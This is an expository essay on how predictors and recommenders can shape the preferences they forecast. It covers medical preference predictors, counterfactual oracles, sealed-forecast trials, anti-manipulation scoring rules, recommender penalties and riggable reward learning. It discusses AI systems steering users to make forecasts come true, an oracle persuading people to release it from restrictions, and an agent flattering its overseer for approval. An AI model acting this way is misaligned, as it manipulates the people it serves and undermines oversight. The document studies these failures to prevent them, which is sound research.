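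Such studies should also record what surrogates think before they see the forecast, because surrogates who defer to it no longer provide an independent judgment. Suppose that in 100 cases a surrogate alone would be right 67 times and the predictor 70 times, and that their errors are independent. They would agree in about 57 cases and be right in 47 of those, or 82%. In the other 43, their disagreement would warn doctors to look for more evidence. If surrogates always adopted the forecast, the two would agree in all 100 cases but be right in only 70. Doctors who took that agreement as confirmation would be overconfident, and no disagreement would warn them to look further.

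Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that shows relatives what the patient wrote on both sides of the question, with dates and sources. In her example, a woman's messages mostly repeat her church's opposition to withdrawing life support, but she has recently told a close friend that she has doubts. A digital twin would tend to reproduce the view she expressed more often, while the search tool would show both. Relatives could judge for themselves, though the tool would expose more of her private life, and the order of the messages could still sway them.

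### Advance directives that arrive filled in

A patient can read a forecast of her own wishes while she is still competent. Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators on the personalised predictor, suggested using it to fill in people's advance directives automatically. Each person would then approve or edit the answers, perhaps with her family. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea, saying it could improve the quality of directives and get more people to take part in planning their care.

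It would also recreate Ana's situation with higher stakes. Many people have no settled view about resuscitation, and the Swiss survey found that few know the odds. They would find the answer box already filled in with a forecast of their own wish, and accepting it would take less effort than changing it.

Suppose 65 out of 100 people would choose resuscitation on a blank form, and the software fills in "yes" for all of them. If the response strength is 0.2, which is within the range found in experiments with films and jokes, 72 will sign for resuscitation, including seven who would otherwise have refused it. The forecast's measured accuracy rises from 65% to 72% without any improvement in the model, a bigger gain than the Swiss prototype's apparent advantage over the same crude rule.

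If a predictive model fills in a patient's advance directive, the patient's signature would make an error in the forecast hard to correct. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that a directive outranks a prediction because it is an act of will as well as evidence of what someone would choose. Once the patient approves the filled-in answer, a forecast that doctors could have questioned becomes an instruction they should normally obey. If the developer later trains the model on signed directives, the forecast will also be used as an independent statement of what the patient wanted.

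Sharadin's argument applies better here than to unconscious patients. A developer could easily score its software by how many answers people leave unedited, and the software would then score better by making people accept its suggestions. Automatic filling could still help people who would otherwise never complete a form. A safer design would ask people for their own answers first, then show the forecast and ask about any difference, but this would take longer, so fewer people might finish.

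### What the defenders reply

The 2026 paper by Earp and colleagues responds in detail to published criticism of the personalised predictor. Its eleven authors include Rid, Wendler and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

Much of the reply compares the predictor with current practice. Surrogates cannot provide the certainty some critics want about what the patient would have chosen. Decades of promoting advance directives, which other critics would rather fund, have had limited success. Even a predictor no more accurate than surrogates could relieve some of their distress and help patients who have no surrogate. The reply recommends protecting privacy by asking people for consent in advance and running the model on local computers. It would also make the predictor optional and leave people responsible for the decision, to protect family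 relationships.

These are reasonable replies, but the paper is too optimistic about accuracy. It cites a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and reports an accuracy of about 85%, which it says would be much better than most surrogates. That figure is the share of people's answers the simulations matched, divided by the share people repeated themselves two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% means matching only 68% of their answers, which is about as good as surrogates are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulations of individuals reproduced their responses with 75% accuracy across 19 studies.

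The paper doesn't answer Sharadin's argument about incentives. He had repeated it in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, a commentary on the 2024 proposal, and added, much like Ammann, that a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to predict. Earp and colleagues respond to the commentary's technical point that small changes in a prompt can alter a language model's output, but not to its moral objection. They don't cite *Predicting and Preferring*.

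The defenders propose making the predictor optional, which protects families who decline to use it but not those who accept it and then defer to its forecast. They also propose keeping people responsible for decisions, which helps only if those people form their own views. A frozen model trained on fixed data has no incentive to influence anyone, but the defenders suggest refining the predictor's forecasts through interactions with surrogates and doctors. This refinement would be harmless if it meant adding a fact, such as that the patient had changed her mind last spring. But if developers rewarded the model when surrogates accepted its answer, it would have an incentive to influence them.

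### Predicting deeper values

Another critic, Schwan, asked whether the predictor should forecast the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that best fits her values. They give the example of a patient who refused intravenous medicine because of a morbid fear of needles. Now that she is unconscious, they argue, doctors shouldn't withhold the medicine just because she would have refused it.

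This makes sense in the example, since an unconscious patient won't feel the fear. But it changes the target of the forecast from a preference a competent person can report to something closer to an idealised preference. It also departs from the usual question in substituted judgement, which is what the patient would have decided.

A change in preferences makes the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate a forecast for an incapacitated patient. She may have left no record of her wishes, she can't answer now, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her. They mainly propose asking competent people what they would want in hypothetical situations and comparing the answers with the forecasts. Where possible, researchers would also ask people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover. Even these answers may not last.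 *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

Such tests compare forecasts with stated preferences. If the patient who fears needles says she would refuse the medicine and the predictor forecasts that she would want it, the forecast counts as wrong, although it is what the defenders want. Someone may also ask for resuscitation because she greatly overestimates her chance of survival. A predictor that corrected for this mistake might forecast a refusal and lose accuracy. The Swiss prototype's 70.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would identify deeper values. As with Ana's idealised preference, developers could also excuse any mismatch by claiming that the forecast reflects what the patient would want on reflection.

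Researchers could avoid some of this by telling people the survival odds before asking about resuscitation, and by asking a patient who fears needles whether she would want the medicine if she were already unconscious. If she answered before seeing the prediction, her answer would be a considered preference that a forecast could get wrong.

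## Forecasting what a person would want if they never saw the forecast

If a patient states her wishes before she sees a prediction, the prediction can't have influenced her answer. Any company that makes forecasts can collect similar answers by keeping some of its forecasts secret. It can then train its predictor to make *counterfactual forecasts*, or forecasts of what would happen if nobody saw or used them.

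### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* because they feared that a very capable oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might use its answers to persuade people to release it from its restrictions.

Their *counterfactual oracle* first commits to an answer. A random draw then decides whether anyone will read it. In a small share of cases the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

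R = I · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because an answer with readers always earns zero. A hidden answer has no readers, so the outcome can't depend on it. The oracle does best by giving the average outcome to expect when its answer stays hidden.

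When the hundred people like Ana read the forecast, a forecast of 0 scored best. If the company scores only sealed forecasts, which people never read, 40% say yes whatever the forecast was. The expected squared error is then 0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p², which is lowest when the forecast p equals the true baseline of 0.4.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stresses in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the draw deciding which forecasts stay sealed has to come after the forecast. A predictor that could tell in advance which forecasts would stay sealed might do well on those and badly on the rest, and its scores wouldn't reveal the difference. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that a predictor trained this way never stops learning, so it can adjust when conditions change. The Swiss resuscitation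 model can't do this because it learned from a fixed survey.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company earned its baseline profit if the forecast stayed hidden, and 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast was public. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts stayed wrong because companies earned 30% more than it forecast. A network retrained on public results would have settled on a forecast of 10.5 for the same company, which would come true but is 75% above the baseline.

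Another of their designs limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This might stop it from composing a persuasive message, but a plain "no" can be enough to change a preference. They advise asking such an oracle only questions where the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The question about Ana's group meets that condition, because "no" is right for most people either way. Yet if the group treats "no" as a forecast of 0, hearing it still leads 32 of them to stop wanting the job.

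### A sealed-forecast trial

Sealed forecasts also let a company measure how much its forecasts sway people. Suppose the assistant forecasts 0.9 for everyone, and a random half of them never see it. The sealed group says yes at 0.4 and the other group at 0.8. The response strength is

s = (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8

The sealed group also shows in one round that the forecast was 50 points too high, whereas retraining took 18 rounds to get close to the baseline even when the forecast's effect faded.

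The formula assumes that a forecast only pulls people toward itself. In an earlier variation, seeing any forecast also added five points to the share who said yes. In the group that saw 0.9, 85% would then say yes, and the formula would wrongly put the strength of the pull at 0.9. Adding a third group that sees a forecast of 0.1 solves this. In that group, 21% say yes, and dividing the 64-point gap between the two groups' answers by the 80-point gap between their forecasts gives the correct strength, 0.8. Comparing this result with the sealed group's answers then gives the five extra points.

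But the third group would read a forecast that the company has no reason to believe. Sealing is easier to defend, because it withholds a forecast without misleading anyone. With sealing, though, the company learns little about s from a good forecast. If the assistant had forecast 0.42, even a response strength of 0.8 would raise the share who say yes only from 40% to 41.6%, which a company could easily mistake for chance.

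Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many people a test like this needs. They assign one of two predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If the shares who say yes are a and b, the minimum number of people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = 3.84 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The table applies their formula to a sealed group and a group that sees the forecast.

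| Response strength | Forecast | Yes, sealed | Yes, after seeing it | Minimum per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 40 | 42 | 4,650 |

With these minimum sample sizes, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. If people respond to forecasts as strongly as they did with films and jokes, a company would need hundreds of people per group to detect the effect of a terrible forecast and thousands for a mediocre one.

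Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all where its effects are too subtle to detect with an affordable and ethical trial. That seems too strict for a film recommender but more reasonable for choices like Ana's, where a nudge of a few points can decide which way her later reflection goes. They also acknowledge that comparing overall shares can miss an effect. If half the group moves toward the forecast and the other half moves away from it, the shares may match, so the test can detect influence but can't rule it out.

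### Leaks

The company must not let a sealed forecast affect anything else it does. If the assistant hides "very likely" from Ana but still uses it to fill her feed with flats abroad, she is not really in the sealed group. Any feed she gets instead will also influence what she wants. A random selection and a list of the most popular items might lead to different baselines, so the company should say which it used.

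Asking a second oracle can also spoil the test. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that after one oracle's answer has stayed hidden, nobody may ask another oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would probably break this rule, because they will want an answer and can ask again in different words. Ana has even less reason to obey it, since she can ask a different chatbot if her assistant has no forecast for her today.

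A person whose forecast is sealed may still be influenced by someone else's, for example if her sister saw her own forecast and talked about it at dinner. If such conversations raise the sealed group's share from 0.4 to 0.5, the company will think its forecast of 0.9 was 40 percentage points too high when it was actually 50 points too high. Sealing the forecasts of whole families or workplaces would reduce the problem, but the trial would need more people.

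### Asking before telling

In a simpler design, like the safer one for advance directives, every forecast stays sealed until the person has said what she wants. The company can then score all its forecasts against answers they couldn't have influenced, and everyone still gets to see their forecast. Asking her again after she has seen it shows whether it changed what she wants.

Unfortunately, a person who wanted help with a decision gets it only after she has decided. She may also stick to the view she has stated, so her second answer could understate how far the forecast would have moved her if she had seen it while undecided. The design therefore measures the baseline well but s less well.

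Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop* uses occasional questions to supervise systems that act on their own. Whenever an AI agent needs a person's judgement, it flips a coin that lands heads perhaps once in 100,000 times. If it lands heads, the agent consults her, and she can take as long as she likes. Whether or not it consults her, the agent acts on its forecast of what she would say if it did.

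This makes a considered preference the target, and the rare consultations provide real answers to check forecasts against. An agent that made 20 such decisions a day for Ana would consult her only about once every 14 years, so it would have to learn mainly from other people's answers and from whatever else it knew about her. Christiano also proposes recording real decisions and testing whether the AI or a person deciding in a hurry better predicts the result of long deliberation.

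However, his design doesn't protect the baseline, because the agent may act before the person answers. If it books Ana's trip before she starts to think about what she wants, the booking may influence her answer. For a clean comparison, the agent would have to wait for her answer whenever the coin came up heads.

### Learning from ordinary records

Many companies have years of records but no sealed group. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when researchers can estimate the effect of forecasts from such records. They train a second model to predict what each person did next from her characteristics and the forecast she received. The company could then use this model to predict what Ana would have said after a different forecast.

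In general, past records can't be used to work out what people would want if they never saw the forecast, because a typical predictor gives the same forecast to everyone with the same characteristics. If everybody who looks up flats abroad gets a forecast of 0.9 and most of them say yes, we can't tell from the records whether they did so because of their existing interest or because of the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when a fixed rule turns characteristics into forecasts, no analysis can separate the two without further assumptions.

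Random variation in the forecasts avoids this problem. Some systems add noise to their outputs to protect privacy, so similar people receive slightly different forecasts and the company can compare their answers. In the paper's simulations, a little noise was enough when data were plentiful. The comparison covers only forecasts that people like Ana had some chance of receiving.

Cut-offs can also help measure how a forecast changes people's answers. Suppose the assistant displays "likely" for estimates of 0.5 and above and "unlikely" for anything lower. People at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but read different words, so the word probably causes any jump in their answers at the cut-off. To apply that result to people far from the cut-off, the company has to assume that the word shifts everyone's answer by the same amount.

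It may be possible to estimate how much forecasts change people's answers if the forecasts vary in a more complicated way than people's wishes do. Suppose that, without forecasts, interest in the job would rise in a straight line with years of experience, but the assistant's forecasts follow a curve. If the answers curve half as much as the forecasts, each point of forecast must be moving the answers by half a point. This conclusion depends on the straight-line assumption, which the same records can't confirm.

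Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all of these methods on census data with simulated responses to forecasts. The tests show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but real users may not satisfy them. One assumption is that forecasts affect people's answers but not their characteristics. A video app violates this assumption because Ana's viewing history is an input to the next forecast and partly a product of earlier ones. Every method also requires a log of the forecast each person received. Keeping these logs takes little effort, and a company that doesn't keep them loses the evidence even when a good experiment has occurred by chance.

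### Fines for exaggeration

Sealing leaves some people without a forecast, at least for a time. Several researchers have instead looked for ways to reward honest forecasts that everyone reads. Ordinary proper scoring rules can't do this, because a predictor can improve its score by issuing a forecast that makes people less divided.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the same formula as the example of Ana's group, in which people move a fixed share of the way from the baseline to the forecast. The paper counts a forecast as honest only if it equals the baseline. Chan adds an audit that is more likely to fine the predictor the further its forecast is from the baseline.

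Chan proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a fine alone, however large, cannot make the baseline the best-scoring forecast unless the baseline is 0, one half or 1. A very small exaggeration improves the score by more than it raises the expected fine. In Ana's group, suppose s is 0.8 and the chance of a fine equals the squared distance from the baseline. A fine of 1, the largest possible squared error for one person, moves the best-scoring forecast from 0 to 0.2. A fine of 5 moves it to 0.38.

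Chan proposes giving the predictor a constant reward and keeping the fine, so that it can gain only by avoiding the fine. The best forecast is then exactly 0.4. But the auditors have to know the baseline, and Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A sealed group would help with both problems, since it reveals the baseline and its answers can serve as training data. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle already works much like this, because every answer that people read earns the same reward.

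### Forecasts with an "if"

Another approach is to give a separate probability for each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind. In an earlier example, the assistant filled people's feeds with foreign flats whenever its estimate reached 0.5, and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both came true. A conditional forecast for those people would be "10% with a local feed, 90% with a foreign one", which is correct whichever feed the company chooses and shows the company how much its choice matters.

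Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition covers every route from the forecast to the outcome and no hidden factor affects both the condition and the outcome. The choice of feed can meet both requirements if people never see the forecast. But if Ana reads "90%", the number can influence her directly, whatever is in her feed, which breaks the first requirement. Conditional forecasts are therefore better suited to cases where people don't see the forecast.

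These forecasts also need careful scoring, because a predictor can sometimes lower its expected error by giving a false forecast. Suppose Ana is choosing between a trial month abroad and staying at home, and wants whichever she is more likely to be glad of. The true chances are 50% for the month abroad and 25% for home, numbers that Boeken and colleagues adapt from an example by Othman and Sandholm. If the forecast is honest, she goes abroad, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor instead gives the month abroad a 20% chance and still gives home 25%, she stays at home, so the false 20% is never checked and the expected squared error is only about 0.19.

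Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, and offer two remedies. One rewards the predictor according to how well the decision turns out for the person, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the predictor to gain from a worse decision. This requires a number for how much Ana values each outcome, and if anyone had those numbers, she would have little need for the forecast.

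Their other remedy is to score only the part of squared error that measures inaccuracy, leaving out the part that measures how divided people are. The company can estimate the inaccuracy by giving many people the same forecast and comparing it with the share who say yes, after a small correction for chance. In Ana's group, a forecast of 0 no longer scores better than 0.4. But any forecast that matches the share who then say yes gets a perfect score, so this rule gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same score in the population with two feeds.

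### Predictors that compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) asks two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If they steer Ana toward a more predictable option, their scores rise together and the differences stay at zero.

In the example above, suppose one predictor gives the month abroad 20% and its rival honestly gives it 50%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, Ana uses the more favourable forecast for each option, so she goes abroad. The dishonest predictor's expected error is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so lying leaves it 0.09 worse off than its rival. Exaggerating an option's appeal doesn't help a predictor either, because Ana then chooses that option and the exaggerated forecast is scored against the outcome.

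Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium under this arrangement, meaning no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts if the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option she would take if she knew the true chances. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can achieve that. The proofs assume every predictor knows the true chances, and give only a weak guarantee about forecasts for options that nobody takes.

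In a small simulation with eight possible actions, models trained without competition became good at predicting whichever action their simulated user took, because they influenced the choice. Their forecasts for the other actions got worse, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete avoided these problems. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. Hudson acknowledges the method still needs testing in a more realistic setting.

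For forecasts of preferences, the awkward assumption is that the decision-maker's preferences are fixed. Hudson's proofs don't cover a forecast that changes what Ana wants. In the simple version of her group, competition happens to help anyway. Suppose two predictors forecast a and b, the company displays only the average, and people move a share s of the way toward it. The first predictor's lead over the second is then

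(1 − s)[(b − 0.4)² − (a − 0.4)²]

so each does best by forecasting 0.4, whatever its rival does. Displaying only the average matters. If people saw both forecasts and gave one predictor three quarters of the weight, with s at 0.8, that predictor could beat an honest rival by forecasting 0.

The next table compares the scoring methods at a response strength of 0.8, first when a forecast only pulls people toward itself and then when seeing any forecast also adds five points.

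| What the company rewards | Best forecast, pull only | Best forecast, five points added |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error after people read the forecast | 0 | 100 |
| The same, with a fine of 5 | 38 | 39 |
| Constant pay, with a fine | 40 | 40 |
| Low inaccuracy, ignoring how divided people are | 40 | 65 |
| Beating a rival, with the average displayed | 40 | 65 |
| Low squared error on sealed forecasts | 40 | 40 |

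A forecast of 65 in the last column comes true, but it is 25 points above what people would have wanted if they hadn't seen it. Only two methods give the baseline in both columns. One of them depends on auditors who already know the baseline, so the company still has to collect some answers from people who haven't seen a forecast.

### A baseline that has already moved

Sealing a new forecast doesn't undo the influence of earlier ones. In the lasting version of Ana's example, 80 of the 100 people want the job after the first forecast and go on wanting it. If the company seals the second forecast for some of these people, 80% of them still say yes, and the company measures a baseline of 0.8. To measure the original 0.4, it would need people who had never seen a forecast. It could keep such a group from launch, but they would still live among users whom its forecasts had influenced.

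If forecasts have lasting effects on what people want, the predictor is again rewarded for influencing them. Suppose one version of the predictor shows everyone a forecast of 0 in the first round, leaving only 8 people who want the job. If the company seals the second-round forecasts, an accurate forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.07, compared with 0.24 if the first forecast had not changed what people wanted. A company that kept whichever version had the best sealed scores over several months would be selecting for manipulation. Scoring only forecasts for people new to the service would prevent most of this.

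Rubi and Johannes consider a more thorough alternative, forecasting a world where the oracle doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers and might build another oracle. A world where nobody could build one might differ so much from ours that many forecasts about it would be useless. Nobody knows how to train such a predictor either, because the outcomes it forecasts could never be observed.

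### Predictors that take account of other predictors

Suppose two companies each seal a random share of their forecasts, and Ana's neighbours use both assistants. People who miss one company's forecast usually still see the other's, so each predictor learns to forecast what people want after reading its rival's forecast. Rubi and Johannes point out that the two predictors can agree only on forecasts that come true once people read them. In the population with two feeds, both could settle on a forecast of 0.9, and each company's sealed group would seem to confirm it.

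A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles* traces the problem to companies making separate random draws. If they shared one draw, the same people would get no forecast from any company, though competitors might not agree to this. A shared draw wouldn't help if the predictor could reason about oracles in general. Asked about a world without itself, it might predict that people would consult a similar system, work out that system's answer, and repeat this reasoning until it reached a self-fulfilling answer.

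Training can also produce a system that pursues something other than the score. Sealed scoring gives a predictor no reward for influencing the people who read its current forecast, but the predictor could still have learned to optimise for later forecasts. The commenters disagreed about how likely this is. Christiano noted that most common training methods optimise each case separately, or nearly so, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

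### A forecast for a world where nobody reads it

A counterfactual forecast can be right and still fail to describe what happens next. If reading any forecast raises the share of people who say yes by five percentage points, then 45% will say yes after reading a correct counterfactual forecast of 40%. A removal firm deciding how many vans to hire should use the 45% figure. The counterfactual forecast is more useful to a hospital deciding which patients need follow-up care, because doctors want to know who would return if they did nothing. Ana's assistant should tell her which kind of forecast it is giving. "You would probably have wanted this if you hadn't asked me" sounds odd, but it is accurate and may remind her that she can still decide either way.

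A forecast of someone's idealised preferences can't be checked, even if it is sealed. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their oracle to questions specific enough for an automatic system to check the answer. Asking whether a treatment will work, for example, is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Ana's idealised preference is never observed, so the company would have to score a sealed forecast of it against something else, such as what she says after a month's thought, and the predictor would learn to forecast that instead. The sealed group's answers are the right comparison for measuring a forecast's effect, but they may be no closer than anyone else's to what these people would ideally want.

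## Limiting how far a system may change preferences

A forecast that is kept secret can't influence the person it describes, but a video app has to show its users something, and whatever it shows may change their tastes a little. Several research groups have therefore tried to limit this influence rather than eliminate it. They either penalise a system for changing people's preferences too much or design its training so that it isn't rewarded for changing them.

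### Testing a recommender before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before any of them see it. The estimate would use only the company's records of the items it offered each user and the ones they picked.

The method trains a neural network on these records to estimate a user's current preferences. An assumed *choice model* converts those preferences and the items on offer into a probability for each possible pick, and training adjusts the network to make people's actual picks more probable. In the paper's choice model, an item's chances rise exponentially with how much the user likes it.

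To test a new recommender on Ana, the company starts with her real history. The network estimates her preferences, the new recommender offers some items, and the choice model simulates her pick. The simulation adds that pick to her history and repeats the process. Many such runs show how the recommender would probably change her preferences. The network has to estimate preferences from histories nobody has produced yet, so it needs past data from varied recommenders.

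The company must then judge whether the predicted changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues list a few *safe shifts* that they somewhat trust and flag anything far from them, instead of trying to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, meaning how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the content there is. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences she would develop under random recommendations.

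They measure distance as how much more the user likes the items she picks than she would have liked them with the safe preferences. Suppose Ana would score a video about foreign flats at 0.9 after two months with the new app, but at 0.4 after two months of random videos. Each such video she watches then adds 0.5 to the distance. The measure covers only items she picks, so if the app also ended her interest in jazz and never offered her any jazz videos, the distance wouldn't include that loss.

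Finally, the company can train the recommender to keep shifts in the user's preferences close to the safe ones. Its reward becomes the sum of three scores for how well the user's picks match her current, initial and natural preferences.

### What the simulations found

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes toward those points. The researchers also assumed, following a theory from economics, that users drift toward tastes they expect their feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have.

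The study compared reinforcement learning systems, which planned ahead, with one-step systems, which considered only the next pick. The table gives the average engagement over a series of picks, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
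| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items its users picked would have been worthless to them under their original preferences. It pushed most users into one small region of the circle. The one-step system had a weaker version of the same effect, even though it never planned ahead.

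The penalty reduced the reinforcement learning system's engagement by about 30%, which left it only 8% below the ordinary one-step system. That is a fairly small loss for keeping people's tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The penalised system's high total is less impressive, because its training rewarded exactly that total.

These systems learned by interacting directly with the simulated users, but a real company would have to train and score its recommender using the network's estimates. When the researchers did this, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the network overestimated the unpenalised system's total, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. A company could therefore use the method to choose between two recommenders, but with a fixed pass mark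 of 5 it would have wrongly approved the unpenalised system.

The researchers chose a setting that would reward a reinforcement learning system for manipulating people, and they acknowledge that real preferences change in more complicated ways, for instance when people learn about the world. The method also depends on the choice model, though a moderately wrong one did little harm in their tests. The simulations show that the approach can work if users behave roughly as assumed, but nobody has yet established that users of a real platform do.

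### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty requires someone to decide how bad each change in preferences is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by steering it deliberately. They train the system so that it gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

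A *path-specific objective* rewards Ana's app for clicks it gets by showing her videos she already likes, but not for extra clicks it gets by changing her taste. During training, a simulation calculates her later clicks as though her taste had developed under some default, such as a random feed. The app then gains nothing by playing a dreary clip about her home town to make her keener on foreign cities, because the calculation leaves out the clip's effect on her taste.

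The paper illustrates this with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. If training calculates rewards as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender trained this way would still adapt to changes in Ana's taste that it had no incentive to cause.

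A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. As in the model by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more.

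The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they think stability would be hard to prove. In their example of how it could fail, the articles that most interest someone with a certain outlook are also the ones that would radicalise him. A recommender that only picked interesting articles would then radicalise him without gaining anything from the change.

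The calculation also combines the feed Ana received with the taste she would have had with a different feed, and the two can't both happen. No experiment can measure that combination over many steps without further assumptions, so a company would again depend on a simulation of its users. Somebody still has to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interest in topics but let the system build their loyalty to the service.

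*MONA* (2025) develops a related idea for agents that carry out long tasks. During training, an overseer considers the likely future and approves or disapproves of each step, and the agent gets no reward for a step's later results. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states, but the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive. If Ana were the overseer, an agent could still gain by flattering her into approving its next step.

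### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

An assistant that learns what Ana wants while also trying to satisfy her can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a child who asks her parents which career to pursue and adopts the first answer she gets. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

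Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". She asks her mother and gets 10 points. She has chosen her goal by choosing whom to ask, though she appears to have learned it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. Rigging can be wasteful as well as dishonest. If asking her mother lost her a point whatever the career, the child would still do it, because she would get 9 points instead of the 1 she would get by asking her father.

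Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent she asks, so the process is *unriggable*. But if the parents disagree, her choice of whom to ask still determines her goal. The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that her goal depends only on facts outside her control. It would be if the parents always agreed, since asking either one would only reveal an answer that was already fixed.

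An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

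A learner may also avoid finding out what people want. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked, because it could give itself half credit for the banker's money while it was unsure. It counted 4.9 points for itself but earned −0.1 by the correct goal. An assistant with a similar flaw might start looking for flats abroad without asking Ana whether she still wants to go. Or it might ask her on a Friday after a row with her boss instead of on a Sunday after lunch with her mother, when she could sincerely give a different answer.

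Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by setting the learner's target to what it would have learned by following a fixed default course of action. For Ana, the target could be her baseline preference, meaning what she would have said if nobody had switched the assistant on. In the simulations, the designers chose asking the mother as the default, so her answer always counted and the agent could no longer choose between the parents.

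This protection makes the assistant harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, and Ana couldn't freely correct the assistant halfway through without giving it a reason to influence her corrections. The method also assumes that her wish already exists and can be discovered. If she has no settled wish until she decides, the default course of action partly determines what the assistant will count as her wish.

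### Eight definitions of alignment

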